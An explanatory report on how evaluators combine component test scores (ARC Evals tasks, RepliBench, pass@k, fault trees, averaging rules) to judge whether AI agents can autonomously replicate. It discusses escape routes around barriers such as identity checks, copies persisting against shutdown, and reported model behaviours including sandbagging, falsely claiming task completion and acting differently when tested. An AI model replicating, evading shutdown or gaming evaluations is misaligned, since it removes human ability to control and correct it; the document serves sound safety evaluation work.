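# Combining component test results into a judgment about autonomous AI replication

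## What is being judged, and why it is tested in pieces

Autonomous replication means that an AI agent obtains computing power, runs a working copy of itself there and keeps the copy running, without human help. Safety researchers study it mostly because it would weaken human control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that spreads by itself stops only when somebody disables every copy, so turning off one machine is not enough. Regulators have an interest too, because the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that require assessment, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

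To judge whether a particular AI system could replicate autonomously, evaluators usually test separate abilities, such as setting up a model on a rented server, and then reason from the scores. They seldom watch a system attempt the whole operation.

### The agent and its copy

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its weights, a very large collection of numbers that determines how it responds. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and act over many steps.

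*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes its reasoning and names its next action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold carries out that action, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This continues until the model returns an answer or gets hopelessly stuck.

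Model weights can't run without other software, so *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a "complete, functional replica" on other machines with no human supervising. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the software environment that runs them. Air and colleagues also include the prompt, which gives the new copy its instructions.

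Definitions of autonomous replication differ in what they require besides copying, so two evaluators could agree on every observed fact about a system and still disagree about whether it can replicate. Kinniment and colleagues studied "autonomous replication and adaptation", which also covers making money, improving oneself and switching strategy when the current one fails. They left out the ability to steal the model's weights from the developer, which many readers would expect to be included, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak or a theft. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) summarises Google DeepMind's related idea of self-proliferation as a continuing loop of earning revenue, acquiring resources, copying and self-improvement.

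All of this concerns ability, which is one condition for a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists two others: a propensity to use the ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. A test in which researchers instruct an agent to copy itself provides no evidence about propensity.

### Three claims of rising strength

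The sentence "this agent can replicate" can express at least three claims, and the evidence that would support them differs a good deal.

The weakest standard is that the agent can make one working copy. Air and colleagues used this standard for their main success rates, counting a run as a success once the new copy answered requests, whether or not it could do anything else.

A stronger claim is that the copies can repeat the process. Air and colleagues call this "a stricter criterion" and scored it separately. It is stricter partly because the second agent starts from whatever the first one left behind, not from a machine that researchers prepared. A faulty installation may work well enough to answer a question but not to support another round of copying.

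The strongest claim is that the copies keep themselves running for months despite obstacles: bills fall due, cloud companies close accounts, owners notice strange activity on their machines, and people may be hunting for the copies. Whether the copies succeed depends on these obstacles as well as on the agent's skill. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy survives ten days on average and produces 0.8 successors in that time. A population of 100 copies then shrinks to about 11 after ten generations, or a little over three months (100 × 0.8¹⁰). With 1.2 successors per copy, it grows to about 620. The agents could be identical in both cases, and the whole difference could come from how quickly people find and remove them.

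Tests have only begun to address this third claim. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a scenario in which an automated process periodically scales down the services that the agent has deployed, which is a real obstacle but surely a milder one than a security team that learns from each encounter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Progress Report* (2026) its conclusion that the agents AI developers use internally could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating without any human knowing, and plausibly had a motive to do so. That finding concerns starting a rogue deployment inside a company's own systems and doesn't show that one could survive for months elsewhere. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had demonstrated persistence only in certain laboratory settings, and that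 a large gap remained between those demonstrations and robust persistence. Three months later Air and colleagues published their chain of successive copies, which adds much more evidence on the second claim than on the third.

Evaluators therefore have to specify which claim about replication they are judging. Making one working copy establishes only the first of the three, though an agent that cannot do so fails them all. Evaluators should also state what the agent had at the start, because money, an open account or a machine already under its control can remove the hardest part of the job.

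### Component tasks and end-to-end runs

A component task tests one ability that evaluators think the whole operation needs. An end-to-end run is one attempt at the whole operation, from the first step to a working copy, with no help or resets. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

Each task in the scheme that Kinniment and colleagues used has four parts: instructions for the agent, instructions for preparing its environment, rules for when a human should simulate the outside world, and criteria for grading the result. The preparation deserves as much attention as the goal. One task asked agents to install an open-source language model on a rented server, and the researchers supplied the account with the cloud provider. Passing would have shown that an agent could install a model once it had an account, but not whether it could open the account itself.

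Whole-run measurements have a milder form of the same weakness. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the earlier edition of the framework, measures how often an agent completes an entire sequence, from recognising that a service is overloaded to replicating and restoring stability. This is close to an end-to-end pass rate. But the agent starts with internal guidance documents and tools for managing the computers, so the test largely omits the step of obtaining computing power from scratch.

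A realistic test of the whole replication process on the open internet would need real money, real service providers, and possibly other people's machines. Some of those steps could be unlawful without the owners' consent. A successful agent would also leave a working copy somewhere that the evaluators may not control. Putting a boundary around the test does not always contain its effects. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists incidents from 2026, most of them during evaluations, in which agents had effects outside the test.

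Human supervision makes the experiment less dangerous but also changes it. In the 2023 work, an overseer checked actions that would affect the outside world before letting them proceed, and sometimes stopped an action and simulated its result. This was sensible, but it takes staff time, and a run with simulated results is not quite a real-world run. Time is a bigger problem for the third claim, because a trial lasting months may end after the developer has replaced the model. Reviews of evidence already lag in this way. For example, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, covers systems available up to mid-2025.

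A second reason for testing in pieces is that end-to-end success can stay at zero while the agent improves. One model that Air and colleagues tested completed the first of two phases in 9 of 25 runs but never produced a working copy. An evaluator who recorded only finished copies would have given it the same score as a model that failed at the first command. Partial scores distinguish these cases and can give some warning before the first complete success.

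Component tests also help to locate which abilities are missing. Bengio and colleagues reported that the models they reviewed could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power, although models scored well on other tasks related to obtaining it. A developer or cloud company can use that result to identify a barrier worth keeping in place and monitoring. If they knew only that the whole operation had failed, they could not tell which barrier had stopped it.

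### The 2023 tests by ARC Evals

The idea that dangerous abilities matter in combination predates the tests. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023) argued that the riskiest scenarios would involve several dangerous capabilities combined, but did not settle which combinations would be worst. The study by Kinniment and colleagues was an early attempt to measure one such combination. They worked at ARC Evals (now METR), which was then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center.

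The researchers built four simple agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and had each agent try each of 12 tasks once. The easiest task was finding a password in a filesystem. Harder ones included setting up a language model on a server, writing a program that would restart the agent after a shutdown, and fine-tuning a model (training it further) to handle longer texts. The researchers overrode refusals because they were testing the agents' abilities, not their inclinations.

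Agents completed the task in 9 of the 48 runs. All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through an online service, two found a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, and the best agent completed four tasks in total.

The failures are more informative than the count. Agents often proposed a plausible plan and carried out many of its steps, then could not get past some difficulty. On the server task, one agent started a large machine and downloaded relevant code but got no further, and another failed to save the key file it needed. On the restart task, two agents never started the service that their solution depended on. Other runs ended with agents repeating themselves in loops or inventing results. When agents delegated work to subagents, they often left out crucial information such as account credentials.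 These problems recurred across different tasks, which suggests weaknesses in persistence and error correction as well as gaps in particular skills.

Two choices in the design of the suite affect what an evaluator can conclude from it. The first is the difficulty of the tasks. The researchers picked tasks that they considered easier than replication itself, and they were fairly confident that an agent able to replicate under messy real-world conditions would solve most or all of them. If they are right, widespread failure is strong evidence that an agent cannot replicate. But an agent could solve all 12 tasks and still fail to replicate, because replication involves difficulties that the tasks leave out, including having to do everything in one continuous attempt.

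The second choice was to vary the obstacles. The agents often failed to create accounts with online services. If every task had begun with opening an account, they might have scored zero on almost all of them, and the scores might then have jumped when that one ability improved. The researchers supplied accounts for most tasks so that they could measure the other abilities separately. As a result, most of the tasks no longer tested whether an agent could open an account as a step toward another goal.

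Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their four agents were "far from capable" of autonomous replication and adaptation, but wrote that the evaluations were not adequate to rule out near-future agents having the ability. Better scaffolds, further training or larger models could each change the result. Their own data offered a little evidence for this. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI had aimed the additional training at helpfulness and harmlessness, not replication. The score therefore applied only to the agents they had built, and somebody else might build a more capable one from the same model.

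Google took up the approach within the year. The technical report *Gemini* (2023) cites the ARC Evals study for its own self-proliferation tests and found that agents were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks. With scores that low, the judgment could rest almost entirely on the argument from failure on easy tasks, without an elaborate method for combining the results.

Higher component scores make it harder to judge whether a system can replicate autonomously. Systems passed many of the tests in RepliBench, a later and larger set of component tasks, but Air and colleagues note that it tests the abilities separately, never in one continuous run. Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control would require systems to use several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise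 treats recent experiments on replication and related abilities as evidence about "specific component capabilities", not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control. An evaluator with mostly good component scores can no longer rely on the simple argument from 2023 that systems cannot replicate autonomously, but does not yet have an argument that they can. It remains unclear what a set of component scores allows one to conclude about the whole operation.

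## Splitting replication into component tasks and reading the scores

Judging the whole operation from component scores requires a claim about how the components fit together. Fault tree analysis, an engineering method, makes that claim explicit. According to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman I missile. The nuclear, aerospace and chemical industries later adopted it.

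### Fault trees and their gates

In fault tree analysis, an analyst starts from an undesired outcome, the "top event", and works backwards to whatever could cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) builds these trees from two basic gates. At an AND gate, the outcome occurs only if every input occurs. For example, an electrical line loses power only when two fuel cells and a battery have all failed. At an OR gate, any one input is enough, so a valve may be closed because of a hardware failure, a human error or a test. The analyst keeps splitting events until the causes are simple enough to examine directly.

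For replication, the undesired outcome is the agent's success, so the inputs are things the agent manages to do, not parts that break. A very small tree might look like this:

- The agent replicates if it obtains its weights AND obtains computing power AND starts a copy AND keeps the copy running.
- It obtains computing power if it rents a machine OR takes over somebody else's.
- It rents a machine if it opens an account AND pays the bill.

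This tree contains two complete routes to replication, one through renting and one through taking over a machine. Engineers call such a route a minimal cut set, meaning a combination of basic events that produces the top event and from which no event can be removed. An agent needs only one route, so one that cannot open an account to rent a machine could still replicate by taking one over.

Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a fault tree covers only the causes the analyst considers realistic, and that it treats every event as either happening or not happening. Both limits are more troublesome for AI agents than for mechanical parts such as valves. Engineers have records of how valves fail, but nobody has a record of how AI agents replicate in the wild. And if an agent sets up a server in three of ten attempts, it isn't obvious whether the analyst should mark that ability as present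 or absent.

The handbook also has a rule for AND gates whose inputs affect each other, which is to define the later input as "B given the occurrence of A". For an agent, the matching number is a step's conditional pass rate, meaning its pass rate among runs that completed all the earlier steps. Separate component tests don't measure this rate, because each starts from a clean setup that researchers prepared.

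### The RepliBench decomposition

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, adapted fault tree analysis to replication in April 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, divided the capability into four domains and kept dividing until they reached abilities they could test. They ended up with 20 task families containing 86 individual tasks, a little over four per family, and ran five models on them. (AISI's *RepliBench* blog post gives 65 tasks in one place and 86 in another, and counts seven models.)

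One domain is obtaining weights, where the agent must copy a model's weights out of a controlled environment. A task family in this domain varies the strength of the security measures, so it tests the same ability with easier and harder tasks.

Some tasks involve obtaining money and computing power. In one family of tasks, the agent signs up for an Amazon cloud account, with simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it faces a "Know Your Customer" check, the identity check that financial firms run on new clients.

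Replicating onto compute means getting a copy to run on a new machine. The most demanding task family AISI describes in this domain is Recursive Replication, in which the agent deploys a copy of itself across a network of machines and the copy then has to do the same.

The last domain, persistence, covers keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods. In one task family, the agent follows a fixed specification to build a system that coordinates a network of machines.

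These families vary widely in size. Signing up for an account is one step, while Recursive Replication combines several steps in a single task and comes close to the stricter standard Air and colleagues used, in which copies can repeat the process. The persistence example has a different problem, because an agent can build a coordination system to specification without showing that it could keep one running for months against people trying to shut it down. AISI ran everything in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers where possible.

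### Results for the models of 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, performed best of the five models. It scored above 50% pass@10 on 15 of the 20 families, meaning it was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The number fell to 9 of 20 on the hardest variants.

The tested models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as choosing and starting a machine on a cloud provider's website or making a cryptocurrency payment. They could copy model weights out of systems with simple security, and they had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to set up deployments robust enough to last and to get past more realistic protection of the weights.

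AISI expected later models to do much better on the identity check because image generation had improved since the tests. But Bengio and colleagues still counted the check as a barrier in their February 2026 review.

TakeOverBench, a third-party tracker that credits its *RepliBench* figures to the paper, gives average scores of 13% for GPT-3.5, 28% for GPT-4, 50% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The small model o3-mini scored 37%, below GPT-4o, despite coming out eight months later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the identity check completely, which anyone quoting its 68% average ought to mention.

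AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. On those, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. These are success rates on a subset, so they aren't directly comparable with the count of 15 families out of 20. The pattern of strengths hardly changed. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models still did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to replicate onto machines and maintain access to them.

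The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025, and TakeOverBench lists none newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither set of scores includes models released in 2026, so an evaluator judging one of them would have to run the tasks again.

### What a pass@10 score means

Pass@10 is a generous measure, and it is easy to misread as an ordinary pass rate. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to score models on 164 programming problems, and worked out how to estimate it properly. The evaluator makes n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for one task is then

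pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, pass@10 comes to 1 − (10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or about 76%.

Calculating 1 − 0.9¹⁰ from the observed pass rate of 10% gives only 65%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased and comes out too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that their own formula requires the attempts to be independent and n to be reasonably large relative to k. If an evaluator makes exactly ten attempts, the formula can return only 0% or 100% for a task, because there is only one possible selection of ten, and it either includes a success or doesn't. Ten attempts per task was AISI's default in the Trends Report.

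If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A pass@10 of 50% therefore corresponds to a pass rate of p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7% per attempt.

Now suppose replication required four such steps in a row. An agent with ten tries at each step would complete all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). With one try at each it would succeed about 0.002% of the time (0.067⁴), or once in 50,000 runs. The same calculation for higher scores gives:

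| Pass@10 at each step | Pass rate per attempt | All four steps, ten tries at each | All four steps, one try at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 21% | 66% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 37% | 96% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 99.6% | 6% |

So an agent can have a pass@10 of 99.9% and still fail half its attempts. The third column applies if the agent can simply try again, but the fourth is closer if a failure gets its account closed or alerts somebody. Retries in the real world are also often not independent.

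The conversion is exact for a single task but not for a family of tasks. Chen and colleagues give three example problems that their model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt, an average pass rate of 36%. The pass@10 values are about 100%, 84% and 5%, which average 63%, but converting that average back gives a pass rate of only 9.5%. The error arises because extra tries add nothing on a task the model always solves and very little on one it almost never solves. If a family's score is an average over its tasks, a pass@10 of 50% is compatible with any average pass rate from 6.7% (all tasks equally hard) to 50% (half always solved, the rest never). The figure of 0.002% is therefore a pessimistic estimate of the agent's reliability, and the published count of families doesn't show how pessimistic it is.

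Pass@k also counts a task as solved even if the agent can't tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues describe it as choosing the best of k samples with an oracle that has access to the tests. Their strongest model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick the best of 100. When they instead picked the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on the oracle. A replicating agent gets this sort of feedback at some steps, such as whether a server starts, but much less about whether a deployment will survive next month.

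Other benchmarks show the same gap between occasional and reliable success. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce astrophysics papers, not whether they can copy themselves, gave each agent three attempts per paper. Every model's best attempts scored well above its average, and the highest average was only 22%. The number of attempts, k, can also change which model looks stronger. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 were statistically indistinguishable with one attempt, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead with ten.

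### Ruling out and ruling in

When the aim is to show that an agent cannot do something, a more lenient test makes failure stronger evidence, so failing all ten attempts tells us more than failing a single one. It still isn't proof, because an agent with a 26% chance of success per attempt fails ten independent attempts in a row about once in twenty times.

AISI draws a conclusion only from failure, as Kinniment and colleagues did with their 12 tasks. If models can't perform all the component tasks, then under AISI's decomposition they probably can't replicate, but success on every task would not guarantee that they can. AISI makes the same point about a perfect score in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

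Failing a component test can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that an agent can replicate. Agents that can replicate would pass a certain component test 95% of the time. Agents that cannot would still pass it 60% of the time, because it covers only part of the job. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability to 15%, and a fail lowers it to 1.4%. The size of that drop depends heavily on the 95% figure. If only 70% of capable agents would pass, because some would use another route or refuse the test, a fail lowers the probability only to 7.7%.

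Developers rely on the strong direction when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting. An inability argument is the part of a safety case which claims that the system is too weak to cause the harm at all. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), such an argument needs the following:

- A red team, playing the adversary, has listed the strategies that could lead to the harm, and is about as good at finding them as real users or the AI itself.
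- The team has designed proxy tasks such that a system which fails them cannot carry out the strategies.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities.
- The system will go on failing while people use and modify it.

The paper's example of a proxy for surviving and replicating profitably on the internet is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. This is a poor proxy, because an agent that fails could still earn money elsewhere and replicate, and setting up an account is much easier than surviving on the internet. The paper also claims that developers can easily show that a system has a dangerous capability by having it pass an array of proxy tasks. But the red team chooses these tasks so that failure is informative, and nothing in that procedure makes success informative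 too. AISI has a better rule, which is not to infer that a system can replicate even if it passes every task.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which concerns AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals, represents the decomposition as a graph of capabilities. It requires that the graph contain every relevant capability, that the tests cover the whole graph, and that the tasks be realistic enough to predict behaviour in deployment. There is no agreed procedure for ensuring that the graph is complete. In practice, evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities to its parts.

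### When a failed component does not matter

The case for ruling out replication assumes that the failed component sits at an AND gate on every route. The models failed RepliBench's identity check outright, and an agent needs to pass such a check to use a bank or any provider that requires one. AISI concludes only that the models would face significant barriers in "traditional financial systems" without human help. The same models handled cryptocurrency transactions well, and the agents in the study by Air and colleagues reached new machines by hacking them, which requires no identification. Failing the identity check therefore rules out some routes, and an evaluator who treats it as ruling out all of them needs to argue that the others are closed too.

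Difficulty getting past hardened protection of the weights limits an agent's ability to replicate only if the weights are secret. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agent built on one doesn't need to steal them. In a fault tree, the analyst can represent this with a "house event", the symbol for something normally expected to occur, and set it to true. The score on the weight-theft test then no longer affects the judgment. The same would apply to a closed model if people leaked or stole its weights.

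Of the three weak points, persistent deployment has the strongest case for being necessary, but only under the more demanding definitions of replication. A copy can't keep running for months unless it can stay on a machine or move to another. An evaluator judging only whether an agent can make one working copy doesn't need to consider persistence.

A system might also replicate by a route that nobody listed, and no test result can rule that out. *Safety Cases* therefore proposes a margin of safety, in which developers show that a system fails even much easier versions of the tasks, so that a missed strategy or a better scaffold would probably not be enough for it to succeed. The RepliBench results already left little margin in early 2025, because a model that passes 15 of 20 task families overall and 9 on the hardest variants fails mostly near the top of the difficulty range.

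### When full marks would mislead

Even if a later model passed every task in RepliBench, replicating outside the laboratory would require things the tasks don't test, including completing several actions in sequence and remaining undetected throughout, according to AISI. AISI adds that its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions. For example, a simulated payment processor has no fraud department.

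Combining the steps of a task can be a separate ability from doing each step. The Trends Report describes models that could retrieve the DNA sequences for a plasmid (a small circular piece of DNA) but struggled to design a whole plasmid, for instance because they joined sequences in the wrong order. An evaluator who tested only retrieval would have overestimated their ability to design plasmids. In replication, the comparable abilities include keeping track of credentials between steps and noticing that an earlier step went wrong, and the agents of 2023 were bad at both.

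An evaluator can add the missing abilities as new components. This helps, but it makes the tree larger and never shows that the tree is complete.

### Scores that are too low

Both halves of the argument also assume that a score reflects what the agent can do, but AISI saw several behaviours that break this assumption. Some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action. Some noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue, and some skipped the parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Others submitted incomplete solutions or stopped early despite instructions to keep going.

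If an agent succeeds twice in ten attempts, fails twice and refuses six times, counting refusals as failures gives a pass rate of 20%. Leaving them out gives 50%, but assumes the agent would have succeeded equally often on the attempts it refused. Without refusals, it might have succeeded anywhere from two to eight times. To judge ability, the evaluator should report refusals separately or remove them by fine-tuning, because other people can remove them too. AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply remove trained-in refusals from open-weight models.

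Weak elicitation, meaning that the evaluators didn't bring out the model's full ability, lowers scores less visibly. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, by almost 40% over the best models with a minimal scaffold. *Safety Cases* calls supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations the gold standard for elicitation, but notes that it can fail, for example if there are too few demonstrations or if the model is better at solving the task by a method they don't include.

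A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model openly reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, although a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. This is moderately reassuring about the 2025 scores, but the monitor checked only what the models wrote, and AISI acknowledges that it could have missed sandbagging.

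Inability arguments will probably become less useful even if evaluators solve these measurement problems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rely on inability arguments and later ones to argue that developers can keep a capable system from causing harm. *Safety Cases* says that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably be able to replicate profitably on the internet. A developer whose model passes most components can no longer point to a failed one and has to estimate how likely the whole operation is to succeed.

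## Averages, weakest links and products

An evaluator who has scored every component still needs a rule for combining the scores. The usual choices are to average them, take the lowest, multiply them, or report the highest level the model reached on a ladder of tasks. The same scores can make a model look fairly good at replication under one rule and unable to do it at all under another, because the rules rest on different assumptions about how replication depends on the components.

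### When every step is needed

Suppose an agent must complete four steps and succeeds at each one 80% of the time. In 100 runs, each step fails 20 times, counting failures that would have happened if the run hadn't stopped early. The number of successful runs depends on how often these failures occur in the same runs.

If the same 20 runs fail at every step, the other 80 succeed. If no run fails at more than one step, 80 runs fail and 20 succeed. If the failures are independent, meaning that failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another, about 41 succeed (0.8⁴ = 0.41).

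For n necessary steps with pass rates p₁ to pₙ, the end-to-end rate always lies within these limits:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ end-to-end rate ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The weakest-link rule gives the upper limit, because the whole operation can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. This limit equals the end-to-end success rate only if every run that passes the hardest step also passes all the others. The lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the steps' failure rates, or zero if that sum exceeds 100%. These limits, called the Fréchet bounds, hold however the steps depend on one another.

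With more steps, the bounds soon become too wide to be much use. For ten steps at 90% each, they run from 0% to 90%, while assuming the steps are independent gives 35%.

The bounds also require each pass rate to be the rate in a complete run, not in a separate test with a clean setup. If each of the four steps scored 80% in separate tests but would succeed only 70% of the time in complete runs, the true lower bound would be 0%, not 20%.

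Multiplying the steps' separate scores gives the correct overall pass rate if the steps are independent, but multiplying conditional pass rates, each measured among runs that completed the earlier steps, gives it even when they are not. Suppose 80 of 100 runs complete the first step and 76 of those 80 complete the second. The second step's conditional pass rate is 95%, and 0.8 × 0.95 gives 76%, the share of runs that completed both. An evaluator who had tested the second step separately and found a pass rate of 80% would have predicted 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

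### The O-ring model

Economists have a well-known argument for multiplying. Michael Kremer, in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), modelled production as a series of tasks in which a mistake at any one can ruin the product. He named the model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In simplified form, output is

Y = A × n × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

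where n is the number of tasks, A stands for capital and general productivity, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives one worker's performance. A q of 95% can mean that the worker ruins the product one time in twenty, or that the worker always takes 5% off its value. Only the first reading suits replication, where the copy either works or doesn't.

In this model, improving one step raises the end-to-end rate more when the other steps are already good. Raising one step from 60% to 70% adds about 2 percentage points if the other three steps are at 60%, but about 9 points if they are at 95%. The end-to-end rate can therefore stay low for a long time while component scores climb, and then rise quickly. Four independent steps all succeed 6% of the time if each is at 50%, and 66% of the time if each is at 90%.

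Kremer also assumed that a firm can't replace one careful worker with several careless ones. The comparison with AI agents is weakest here, because an agent can often retry a failed step.

### When one route is enough

At an OR gate, where any one of several routes will do, the limits are different:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ chance that at least one route works ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

If an agent has four routes that each work 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works ranges from 20%, if all four work in the same runs, to 80%, if no two work in the same run. It is 59% if the routes are independent.

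The weakest-link rule is a mistake here because a bad route does no harm when a better one is open. Averaging is also a mistake, because adding a fifth route that never works lowers the average from 20% to 16% without changing the agent's chances. These limits assume that the agent tries as many routes as it needs. An agent that commits to one route succeeds only at that route's pass rate, and a failed attempt might alert somebody who closes the others.

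Most decompositions contain both AND and OR gates. Suppose an agent can obtain computing power by renting a machine (30%) or taking one over (40%), and must also obtain its weights (90%), start a copy (80%) and keep it running (70%). The chance of obtaining computing power is between 40% and 70%, or 58% if the two routes are independent. The chance that the whole operation succeeds is 29% if all five results are independent, but without some knowledge of how the failures overlap, we can conclude only that it is at most 70%.

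### Two models with the same average

Suppose evaluators test two hypothetical models on four necessary components. One, the even model, scores 60% on all four. The other, the uneven model, scores 95%, 95%, 50% and 0%. On the ladder, the components are levels in that order, and a model's level is the number of components it passes before its first failure.

| Rule | Even model | Uneven model | Which ranks higher |
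|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60% | 60% | Tie |
| Weakest link | 60% | 0% | Even |
| Product | 13% | 0% | Even |
| Limits under any dependence | 0% to 60% | 0% | Even, or a tie |
| Ladder, pass mark 50% | Level 4 | Level 3 | Even |
| Ladder, pass mark 90% | Level 0 | Level 2 | Uneven |

If the zero is real and the component is necessary, the uneven model can't replicate, and an evaluator who reported only the averages would miss the main difference between the two models. The ladder result depends on where the evaluator sets the pass mark, which is a reporting choice unrelated to the models.

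The average still sets an upper limit on the end-to-end rate. When every component is necessary, that rate can't exceed the lowest score, which is never higher than the average. If the steps are also independent, the end-to-end rate is the product of their scores, and for a given average that product is largest when all the scores are equal. An average of 60% over four such steps therefore caps the end-to-end rate at 13%.

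The gap between 13% and 0% is also uncertain. If the uneven model's zero on the last component comes from ten failed attempts, its true pass rate there could still be as high as 26%, which would raise its product to about 12%. A pass rate of 29% would put it ahead of the even model. A forecaster should probably worry more about the uneven model, since improving on that one component would be enough to make it the more capable of the two. With a pass rate of 95% there, it would succeed 43% of the time.

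### What averages are good for

Averages are much less noisy than the alternatives. Suppose an evaluator tests the even model ten times on each component. Each score would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points from chance alone, but the average of the four scores would have a standard error of about 8.

The lowest score is less reliable. All four true rates are 60%, but the lowest of the four observed scores will be about 44% on average, because the evaluator is picking the component that scored worst by chance. This error makes the model look safer than it is. An evaluator who relies on a weak component should test it again and use only the new attempts. The product doesn't have this bias if the evaluator tests the components separately, but its typical error is 7 percentage points, more than half the true value of 13%.

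Averages also follow general ability. Many component tasks need the same skills, such as reading error messages and following instructions, so a better model tends to improve on most of them at once. An average over many tasks is a sensible way to compare one generation of models with the next, whereas the score on the weakest component could stay at zero for years and then jump.

### The rise from 5% to 60%

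The *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains the best-known average in this field, which rose from under 5% to over 60%. AISI calculated a model's success rate on each task, then averaged those rates across tasks. A model that succeeded in three of ten attempts scored 0.3 on that task. Reaching 60% on this measure is therefore much harder than reaching 60% on pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds.

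The 11 evaluations in the average come from all four RepliBench domains. The report calls them "tasks", but RepliBench's evaluations are families of tasks, so it is unclear whether a family with many tasks counts for more. Both models above 60% were closed-weight, meaning their developers keep the weights private.

AISI calculates the standard error from the spread of success rates across tasks. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the standard error over 11 tasks would be about 11 points. A rise of more than 55 points is far too large to be noise of this kind, but a five-point gap between two models could easily be noise, and AISI warns against reading much into small differences.

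An average success rate of 60% across the 11 components is not the probability that a model can replicate. If every component were necessary, the end-to-end success rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 60%. If the components were also independent, it would be at most about 0.4%. But some components are probably alternatives to each other. For those, the average can be too low, because a model needs only one of them to succeed.

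The domain scores from the third quarter of 2025 give a better idea of how much the rule matters. AISI published the top score in each domain: 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for replicating onto it and 70% for persisting there. Treating the four domains as necessary steps gives:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 70% |
| Weakest link | 46% |
| Product | 22% |
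| Limits under any dependence | 0% to 46% |

The four top scores may belong to different models, in which case no single model would do as well as this table suggests. Each domain score is also an average over several tasks, so 84% is not the chance that an agent obtains a machine. The calculation is useful mainly as a warning, because someone could quote either 70% or 22% from the same four scores and sound equally authoritative. AISI's remark that models struggle to persist on machines presumably describes the five models as a group better than it describes the best one, which scored 70%.

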